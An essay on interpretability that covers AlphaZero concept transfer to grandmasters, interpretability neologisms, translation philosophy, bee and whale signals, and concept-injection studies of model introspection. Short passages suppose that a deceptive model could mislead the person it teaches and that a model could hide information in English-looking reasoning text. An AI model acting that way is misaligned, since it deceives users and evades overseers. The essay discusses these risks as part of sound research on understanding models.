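Chess allows a more direct test, because people can try to learn a machine's concepts and researchers can score how well they do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

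*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes the method step by step. AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search uses these suggestions to explore many possible continuations before AlphaZero moves.

The researchers first collected positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, when it already played better than any human, and kept the positions where the two chose different moves. According to Schut, they found 3,974 such positions in 1,308 simulated games.

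For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others that its search had rejected. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred its choice because of some concept, and that this concept corresponded to a direction $v$ in the network's activations. If $z_t^+$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $z_{t,j}^-$ is the activation at the same point in rejected continuation $j$, then the direction had to satisfy

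$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \qquad \text{for every } t \text{ and } j.$$

If a plan worked by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions with few non-zero entries, so that each would capture a single idea and little else.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, the resulting directions satisfied the inequality in 90 to 92% of new cases. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations along the more accurate directions, it solved more puzzles on the corresponding themes. AlphaZero therefore seems to use these directions when it chooses moves.

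### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the candidate directions fitted only one position or captured familiar ideas. To remove those that did not generalise, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on others.

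Another student practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If the first student improved more on the concept, it had probably learned something specific rather than just getting better at chess in general. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games into the network, and extracted the main directions of activation for each set. They then tested how well the first $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct a concept:

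$$\text{novelty}(k) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

If the human games leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's games an error of 0.3, the score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

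This score is indirect evidence of novelty, because it shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as measured with AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might know the idea but rarely have a chance to use it. Schut also points out that a new chess concept may apply familiar ideas, such as sacrificing material, to unfamiliar arrangements of pieces. Concepts like this are new in a weaker sense than the one Pierucci and colleagues have in mind.

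### Teaching the grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and part of its calculations, but no name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers do not say which player achieved which result:

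| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

The first three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so their improvements amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, which later allowed White to sacrifice the queen in one line of AlphaZero's calculations. Provoking a pawn like this is a familiar idea, but the researchers thought connecting it to a slow, strategic queen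 sacrifice might be new. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

Other concepts were harder to learn. In one, AlphaZero preferred to gain space when most players would try to win back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the initial puzzles but later rejected a similar plan because it let the opponent keep the extra material. Schut reports that performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

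Schut describes the average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, as statistically significant. This standard error seems too small, because whole-number changes with this mix of rises and falls would give one of at least 0.3 if each of the 13 concepts counts once. An average improvement would still be likely, but its size would be much less certain.

### Whether the players learned the concepts

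The study does not rule out practice effects, because it had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only four puzzles per concept, the second test could still have been easier by chance.

Schut also acknowledges that the researchers did not test the players on a concept they had not studied, so the players might just have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to prefer. Schut replies that these players already worked extensively with chess engines, which makes this explanation less likely. Schut adds that general improvement would be valuable anyway, but this does not show whether the players learned particular concepts. The student networks give better evidence of specific learning because the researchers compared them with networks taught on random positions.

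The scores may also underestimate what the players learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. A larger study could address these problems by teaching each player only some of the concepts and testing that player on all of them.

It is also unclear how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so they may have discarded the ones hardest for people. Their results suggest that people, or at least exceptional players, can learn some machine concepts, but do not show that they can learn most of them.

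The researchers also tried to interpret the concepts by finding which human-labelled concepts tended to occur with them. For example, the concept in the bishop puzzle was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. In two cases that Schut illustrates, a student network that was taught one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, even after accounting for the benefit of general practice. Such links partly explain a concept, as English words can hint at the meaning of "gezellig". But Schut notes that any description in ordinary words will make a concept resemble existing ones, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

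### Inventing words to share with a model

In *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose neologisms for language models. Each new word would refer either to a human concept people want to teach a model or to a machine concept people need to learn. A good neologism should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

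To process a word, a language model first converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can add a new word by creating a new embedding and leaving all the model's other parameters unchanged. They then adjust the embedding on examples of the behaviour that the word should produce. If $x_i$ is a request containing the word and $y_i$ is a suitable answer, a simple version of this training looks for the embedding $e$ that minimises

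$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, e).$$

This makes the suitable answers more likely when a request contains the new word. Nothing else in the model changes, so it handles requests without the word exactly as before.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a "length neologism" that let them control the length of a model's answers, and a "diversity neologism" that made the answers vary more when they sampled several. People already had both concepts, so these examples show that people can teach a model a precise new word, but they don't show that people can learn an alien concept from a model.

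In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord asked models to explain the new words in ordinary language. The researchers tested each explanation by replacing the word with it in a request and checking whether the model still behaved as intended. Some explanations led them to what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model.

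A machine-only synonym is a small, well-identified example of an association that people do not share. People can learn to use one by memorising what it does, as they would an arbitrary word in a foreign language. But these synonyms do not show that the model has a concept people lack, because they may reflect an accident of how the model stores words, and the behaviour they produce can be familiar.

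### Testing whether someone has learned a machine concept

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that models could teach people their concepts through conversation. In this approach, which they call "agentic interpretability", a model would keep track of what a person knows, offer explanations and examples, and adapt them as the person learns. For example, a chess model might design puzzles for a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans.

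They propose to test the person by seeing whether they can predict the concept in new cases. Let $c_i$ be the value that the machine assigns to case $i$, such as whether a particular neuron is active, and let $\hat c_i$ be the person's prediction. With $n$ new cases, the person's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat c_i = c_i],$$

which is the fraction they predict correctly. The concept need not have a name or a definition. For a machine's notion of a good answer, the person would read new answers and predict which ones the machine would rate highly. If the researchers cannot find out the machine's own value for each case, they have to measure something less direct, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

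This test fits the idea that having a concept involves being able to apply it. In the AlphaZero study, the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move rather than judge whether a particular concept applied. A player could therefore recognise the concept but miss the move by calculating badly, or find the move for another reason.

People can predict a model's outputs accurately without having learned the concept it uses. Suppose someone believes that a model gives higher ratings to flowery language and predicts its ratings correctly 90% of the time. The model might instead be responding to long sentences, which are common in flowery writing. To separate the two, the test would need to include plain answers with long sentences and flowery answers with short ones. For an unfamiliar concept, researchers might not know which cases to include, but they could look for some by intervening on the model's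 activations.

Kim and colleagues note two problems with learning from a model through conversation. Models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and a deceptive model might mislead the person it is supposed to teach. They therefore consider other methods more suitable for high-stakes safety checks. But when researchers can read the relevant state directly, the prediction test doesn't depend on the model's honesty. A false explanation would usually lead to wrong predictions, and a person who predicted well would have learned something about the state, even if no one could put it into words.

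## How does understanding an internal code differ from understanding a language?

Understanding a language and understanding an internal code depend on different evidence, so a person can do either without the other. Words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a world they share, while an internal code consists of causes and effects inside one system. A model that explains its concepts in conversation has to use a language it already shares with people. Most people who talk to a language model understand its English but know nothing about its activations. In contrast, the engineer who studied the magnetic robot worked out its internal code even though the robot has no language.

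### What gives words their meaning

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who must translate an unknown language without an interpreter or a dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a local person says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the evidence equally well, since these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate the local word for "same". Quine argued that she could always make a different translation of "gavagai" fit by changing how she translated such words. Several complete translations could therefore fit everything the speakers do and still conflict with each other, and he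 thought no further fact would decide between them.

Even this sceptical argument starts from the assumption that the linguist sees the same rabbit as the speaker and can tell when the speaker agrees or disagrees with a sentence.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand speakers of an unfamiliar language. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter must work out both from which sentences they hold true. If Kurt says "Es regnet", the sentence might mean that it is raining, or it might mean that the sun is out, and Kurt might be wrong about the weather. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which is to assume that speakers are mostly right and look for the translation that makes them so. If Kurt and his neighbours accept the sentence mainly when it is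 raining near them, it probably means that it is raining. For this to work, the interpreter must know what the speakers' surroundings are like, and their beliefs must respond to those surroundings in much the way hers do.

Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to have doubted that shared surroundings are enough for understanding. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him", he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Just before this, he says that a visitor to a country with strange traditions might master its language and still not understand its people. On a common reading, words have meaning only as part of the activities in which people use them, such as promising, trading or mourning, and a lion takes part in few of these. The remark is too short to settle much. Lions, like people, hunt, eat and raise young, so we might understand some of what a lion said.

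None of the three arguments depends on what happens inside the speaker's head. Two people whose brains store the concept of a rabbit quite differently can mean the same thing by "rabbit". A person's brain can also represent a difference that their language has no separate words for. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of Russian, which has separate words for lighter and darker blue. English can use "blue" for both, but English speakers can still see the difference.

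### Reading the honeybee dance

People have learned to read one animal signal very well from behaviour alone. In the 1940s, the zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out how a honeybee that has found food tells other bees in the hive where it is. On the vertical surface of the comb, in the dark, the bee runs forward in a straight line while waggling her body, circles back and repeats the run. The angle between the run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive. The longer the run lasts, the further away the food is:

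$$\text{bearing of food} = \text{bearing of sun} + \text{angle of run}, \qquad \text{distance} \approx k \times \text{duration}.$$

$k$ varies between bee populations, but about 1 kilometre per second is typical of some. Suppose a bee waggles for 1.5 seconds at 40 degrees to the right of vertical when the sun's bearing is 150 degrees clockwise from north. The food is then at a bearing of 190 degrees, slightly west of due south, and about 1.5 kilometres away.

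Von Frisch tested this reading by setting out scented stations at different places and counting the bees that came. But the recruits might have found the food by smell, as Adrian Wenner and his colleagues argued in the 1960s. In 1975, James Gould answered this objection by making dancers and recruits measure the dance's angle from different directions. Bees treat a bright lamp in the hive as the sun and measure the angle from it instead of from vertical. Gould painted over the small extra eyes on top of the dancers' heads, which made the dancers less sensitive to light. They ignored the lamp and danced relative to vertical, while the recruits interpreted the dance relative to the lamp. By moving the lamp, Gould could send recruits towards places that the dancers had never visited.

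In 2005, Joe Riley and colleagues used radar to track bees recruited by a dance. The bees flew roughly the direction and distance that the dance indicated. When the researchers released bees away from the hive, the bees flew the same course from the new starting point and ended up where there was no food.

Another experiment showed that the duration of the run reflects how much the scene has moved across the dancer's eyes. Bees that flew to food through a narrow patterned tunnel, where the walls streamed past at close range, danced as if they had flown much further, and recruits searched at the greater distance. Bees treat the movement of the scene as a measure of distance, much as bats treat the delay of an echo.

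Von Frisch worked out the dance without recording from a bee's brain, and researchers still know only parts of how a recruit's brain turns the dance into a flight. The dance was relatively easy to read because it conveys very little, and an observer can go to the place it indicates and check.

### Structure without meaning in whale codas

Sperm whale codas, the short patterns of clicks that the whales exchange, are harder to interpret because nobody can yet check them against anything as definite as a patch of flowers. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from whales near the Caribbean island of Dominica. They found 18 rhythms (patterns of gaps between clicks) and five tempos (total coda lengths). Whales also stretch or shorten a coda gradually from one repetition to the next, and sometimes add an extra click. Whales calling together tended to match each other's changes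 in length.

Combining these features gives nearly ten times as many distinguishable codas as researchers had recognised before, but this count covers only the codas' forms. Some codas carry information about which whale is calling, but researchers know very little else about what codas convey. Similarly, someone who had never seen writing before could discover that English texts use 26 letters, and that "q" almost always comes before "u", without understanding a word.

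In 2025, Gašper Beguš and colleagues also reported that codas contain patterns similar to vowels. In human speech, the vowels "a" and "i" differ in which frequency bands are strongest. The researchers found that clicks have one strong band in some codas and two in others, and that in some codas the bands shift in frequency from click to click, as in a diphthong. The recorder's position relative to the whale also affects how a click sounds, but the researchers argue that this does not explain the patterns, which recur across individual whales and in their exchanges.

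The comparison with vowels is acoustic and does not show that swapping one "vowel" for the other would change what a coda conveys. Neither group played altered codas to whales to test whether the whales respond to these differences. Both groups found features that whales could use to convey something, but the evidence that whales do so remains weak. Gould and Riley could settle the equivalent question about bees because they knew where a bee that understood the dance should fly.

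### When translation needs no dictionary

Translation might still be possible even if we don't know what any signal means. In 2023, Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise set out conditions for this, with whales in mind. They propose considering a very large set of possible translators and keeping the one whose output makes the most sense.

A simplified version of the argument shows why this could work. Suppose that each wrong translator turns a fraction $\alpha$ of messages into nonsense, such as a whale that dives to a depth of Tuesday. A wrong translator then gets through $m$ independent messages without producing any nonsense with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. If there are $N$ candidates, the expected number of wrong translators that survive is at most

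$$N(1-\alpha)^m.$$

With a trillion candidates and $\alpha = 0.1$, 306 messages are enough to reduce this number to about 0.01. With a trillion times as many candidates, 569 messages are enough.

The method, which rejects translations that look implausible, needs a language complex enough for mistakes to show. The bee dance would be too simple, because a translator that swapped east and west would still produce a sensible report every time. The correct translation also has to look plausible to people, or they would reject it along with the wrong ones. If Wittgenstein was right that we could not understand a talking lion, a faithful translation of its speech might look like nonsense.

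Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for simplified models of language and tested them on artificial data. They did not show how a computer could search through so many translators in a reasonable time, and their argument is not evidence that whales have a language. But it makes Davidson's principle of charity measurable, because they, like Davidson, choose the translation on which the speakers make the most sense.

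### Fluent English from an unfamiliar code

Language models present the reverse problem, because people understand what the models write but have to discover the code that produces it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92. A parallel path handled the last digits, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, which means that the sum must end in 5. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

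When the researchers asked how it had reached this answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the one, and then add the tens. That method works, but it does not match the paths the researchers traced. The model probably learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, and learned to add separately, by getting sums right, so nothing in its training forced the two to agree.

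People also misdescribe how they reach decisions. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the rightmost pair, but explained their choice by its quality. In both cases, a listener understands every word but learns little about the process behind the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's code is not specific to any human language. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features became active each time, including features for smallness and for opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model produced a word similar to "small" in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more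 than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

An experimenter who can't read Chinese could therefore use what she learned from English prompts to change the meaning of a Chinese answer, although she would need someone else to confirm that it worked. A fluent Chinese speaker could talk to the model for years without discovering the shared features.

The text a model writes, like its internal code, may not mean what readers assume. David Bau points out in the interview with Persuasion that models mix English, Chinese and other languages in their written reasoning unless developers train them to keep it readable. He adds that a model could use words that look like English to carry other information.

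### Asking a model what it notices

If models could observe and report their own internal states, researchers could learn about the internal code from what the models say. Scholars disagree about whether even people can do this reliably, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some consider human introspection an elaborate illusion. With a language model, researchers can at least insert a known state and check whether the model reports it.

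Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. To find a pattern for a concept $c$, such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation $h$ when the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations at one layer, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

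$$v_c = h(c) - \text{average of } h \text{ over other words}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, v_c.$$

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept. Without the requirement on order, a model that was already talking about bread could have inferred the injection from its own words.

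Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to detect an injection when there was none. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often. In many failed trials, the model detected nothing. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then added that the ocean remained calm. Anthropic describes the ability as "highly unreliable and limited in scope".

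In another experiment, which did not ask the model about injections, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. The model usually said afterwards that the word was an accident. But when he also added the "bread" pattern to the model's activations from just before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier internal states, and not only the text, to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

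Other groups have repeated the main experiment on openly available models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines a smaller model, Gemma 3.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named it correctly | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
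| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers and used figures from the best layer. For Qwen, the best layer for reporting was different from the best layer for naming.

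The last row suggests that training partly hides the ability. Developers often teach models to deny having thoughts, and removing the direction associated with refusal made Gemma report far more of the injections. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar effect in another Qwen model. The researchers injected a concept during an earlier part of the conversation and ended the injection before asking the model about it. By default, the injection hardly changed the model's answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with false alarms in 0.8% of trials.

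### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

In all the open models, naming the concept was much harder than detecting that something had happened. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also found that wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones often came later. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers.

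They conclude that these models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. A correct name would then come mostly from the injection, which keeps pushing the model to talk about the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports part of this by tracing detection and naming to largely separate mechanisms in Gemma. Soon after the injected layer, certain features respond to many different disturbances and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". This circuit is missing from the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, which reported injections about as often without one as with one.

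Lederman and Mahowald's controls show how easily an injection can distort answers. In one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than this in the same setting, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain the whole result. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection.

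Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more general objection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were always true together, so a correct answer does not show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

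Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something in the model's internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must have a representation of another of its representations. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers grew too large would often be right, but it would meet only the first condition. In a different kind of experiment, earlier researchers asked models to predict labels based on their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input predicted those labels as well as the models did, so that experiment does not meet even the first condition.

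Reporting where an injection occurred is a more demanding test than reporting whether one did. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words and asked the model which one, or whether there had been no injection. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written. Averaged over several ways of labelling the words, three models picked the right position in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The models did much worse when the researchers wrote the concept into the text at that position instead of injecting it, and worse than chance when the injection was a random pattern of the same size.

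So the models respond to more than the presence of an odd word or a large disturbance. But Zou and colleagues used only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so the rates would probably be lower for concepts in general. They also traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. The first group affects whether the model reports a position, and the second affects which position it reports. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different word, the models most often named that word instead.

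Part of the disagreement is about terms. Zou and colleagues count detecting an unusual internal state as introspection if the model's report depends on the state through an internal route and is not a direct translation of the state into an answer. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such. Both sides agree that correct answers are not enough to show introspection and that researchers have to study the mechanism. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) takes the same view.

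### States that models do not report

Someone who relies on a model's own reports can miss an internal state that is affecting its behaviour, as *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) shows. Researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But without such training, none of their ways of asking produced reports beyond those in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Whether such a state involves any feeling is a separate question.

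Models can also mistake the source of a state. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that takes in images and text often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture. When the researchers replaced the picture's internal states with those for a plain grey image early enough in the network, the model could again report the concept as injected. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reviews the injection studies and concludes that results depend on the task and on how researchers intervene.

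Such failures may occur partly because a model can put only part of its code into words. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of the Jacobian lens work in *No Space Like J-Space*, a model can usually report an injection in the small part of its activations that the lens can read, but usually not one outside it. The method for counting characters in a line lies largely outside this part, and the parallel paths for addition may too.

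These experiments also don't require a model to describe its internal code. A model that reports "bread" has at best identified what one state is about. To report its code, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have had to report that it estimated the size of a sum and worked out the last digit separately. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to this in 2025, when they trained models to give particular weights to different considerations when making choices. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Singh and colleagues note that the models might have learned facts about themselves during training without observing the process as it happens, much as a person can know that they are stubborn without noticing each stubborn decision.

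### Reading beliefs and goals from internal states

David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers should aim to read a system's beliefs and goals from its internal states rather than its reports. He calls this propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is closed. An active feature for bridges shows that the system is processing something about bridges, but not whether it believes that the bridge is closed, wants it closed, or is only considering the possibility. Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", a running record of all such attitudes. He allows the entries to be states that merely resemble beliefs and goals, so researchers can proceed without agreeing on whether AI systems really have them.

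Current tools fall well short of this. A list of active features leaves out how the concepts fit together, and natural language autoencoders often invent details. A method called DISCOVER may help show how concepts combine by separating an item from its role, such as the cat from its role as the chaser in "the cat chases the dog". According to Techno-Science's *Forschende untersuchen das Gehirn einer KI und manipulieren ihre Antwort*, researchers gave a model the sum −2 + 3 × −4 and replaced its internal state for the 3 with one for an 8. The model answered −34, the correct result for the altered sum, instead of −14. Across 31 kinds of change, the answers changed as expected 90.3% of the time on average, though all the tasks were well defined and the work is still a preprint.

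Researchers tested that decoding by checking whether the predicted answer appeared. A translation has to fit the way speakers use their words with each other, and speakers can reject it. An internal state is not addressed to anyone, so nobody can say that a decoding got its meaning wrong. But a translator cannot directly change one part of what a speaker's sentence means and watch what follows. Researchers can do something close to this with a network, although rival decodings of the same network can sometimes pass the same tests. Quine thought that even complete knowledge of the physical facts, including those about the speaker's brain, would not settle what "gavagai" means. If he was right, better access to internal states would not remove every uncertainty about meaning.

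Reading beliefs and goals requires both kinds of evidence. Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction. Its goal might be to reach its charger, which it believes is on the left, or to avoid the charger, which it believes is on the right. The turn fits both, just as Kurt's words fitted more than one combination of meaning and belief. Researchers with access to the robot's memory can record its state many times with the charger on each side, compare those recordings with its state at the junction to infer where it believes the charger is, and then infer its goal from the turn. But this works only if the robot was usually right about the charger's location during the recordings, so their decoding also depends on a form of Davidson's charity.

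## How can anyone tell whether a decoding is correct, and how much it leaves out?

A decoding of a brain or a trained network can pass several tests and still be wrong, and nobody knows the correct answer to check it against. To find out how far they can trust a method, researchers can apply it to something people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the chip that runs a computer's programs. They simulated a well-known 1970s design with about 3,500 transistors (tiny electrical switches) while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they could record every part at once and remove any part.

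They removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of a brain. A little under half of the removals affected none of the games, and about as many stopped all three. The remaining transistors mattered to only one or two games. The games are programs that the chip reads from memory, and a transistor does something much simpler, such as helping to add two binary digits. A transistor can matter to just one game because only that game needs that step. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong.

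Tuning curves were also misleading. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function was not directly related to it. Searching for patterns in the joint activity of all the transistors worked better, revealing the clock signal that synchronizes the chip and the signal that sets whether it reads from or writes to memory. None of the methods revealed the levels that engineers use to explain the chip, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers that hold numbers, and these carry out a program's instructions.

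The chip can be fully understood, because engineers designed it and enthusiasts later reconstructed its wiring from photographs. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) recalls Yuri Lazebnik's older question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while Lazebnik's biologist would get a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each, and note which ones buzzed strangely.

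Researchers who study artificial networks can trace the wiring too, but no engineer grouped a network's parts into units such as adders, so the researchers have to discover which groupings matter. A chip is unlike a brain in many ways, and methods that fail on one might do better on the other. The test shows that a method can produce orderly results and still miss how a system works, but it doesn't give an error rate for neuroscience.

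### Several explanations of one small network

Even complete access to a network does not guarantee a single explanation. Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. Its four neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$
$$h_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_4 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1),$$

and it answers yes if $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ is above 0.5.

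The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ could do the task without the other two, since $h_1$ counts the ones and $h_2$ cancels the count when both inputs are 1. The neurons $h_3$ and $h_4$ could also do it, since each detects one of the two cases where the answer is yes. There are 15 ways to keep at least one of the four neurons and delete the rest, and six of them leave every answer correct. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour might find either pair. If they then deleted the other pair, the answers would stay the same, which would seem to confirm that the deleted pair was irrelevant.

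Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked systematically for such rival explanations. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They sometimes started from a circuit and tried to work out what it computed, and sometimes started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They found rivals in every case they tested. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

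Some rival explanations describe the same thing in different terms, like a temperature given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Others give conflicting accounts of what happens inside the network, as with the two pairs of neurons. Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, so it is unclear how common serious rivals are there. But an experimenter can often find a measurement on which two explanations differ, an advantage that, according to Quine, his linguist lacked. In the example, either pair alone would produce a total of 1 when the answer is yes, but the full network produces 2. The exact total therefore shows that both pairs contribute, which the yes-or-no answers could not.

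### Tests that any explanation can pass

A common causal test starts with a proposed algorithm and a map that links the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. The researcher then uses activation patching to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test's strictness depends on which maps the researcher allows.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. This is roughly because an activation often contains enough information to recover the input. A sufficiently complex map could recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and assign the result to the activation. To change one of the algorithm's variables, it could use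 any activation that leads the network to the required output. The test would then reveal almost nothing about the network, because the map would be computing the algorithm's steps.

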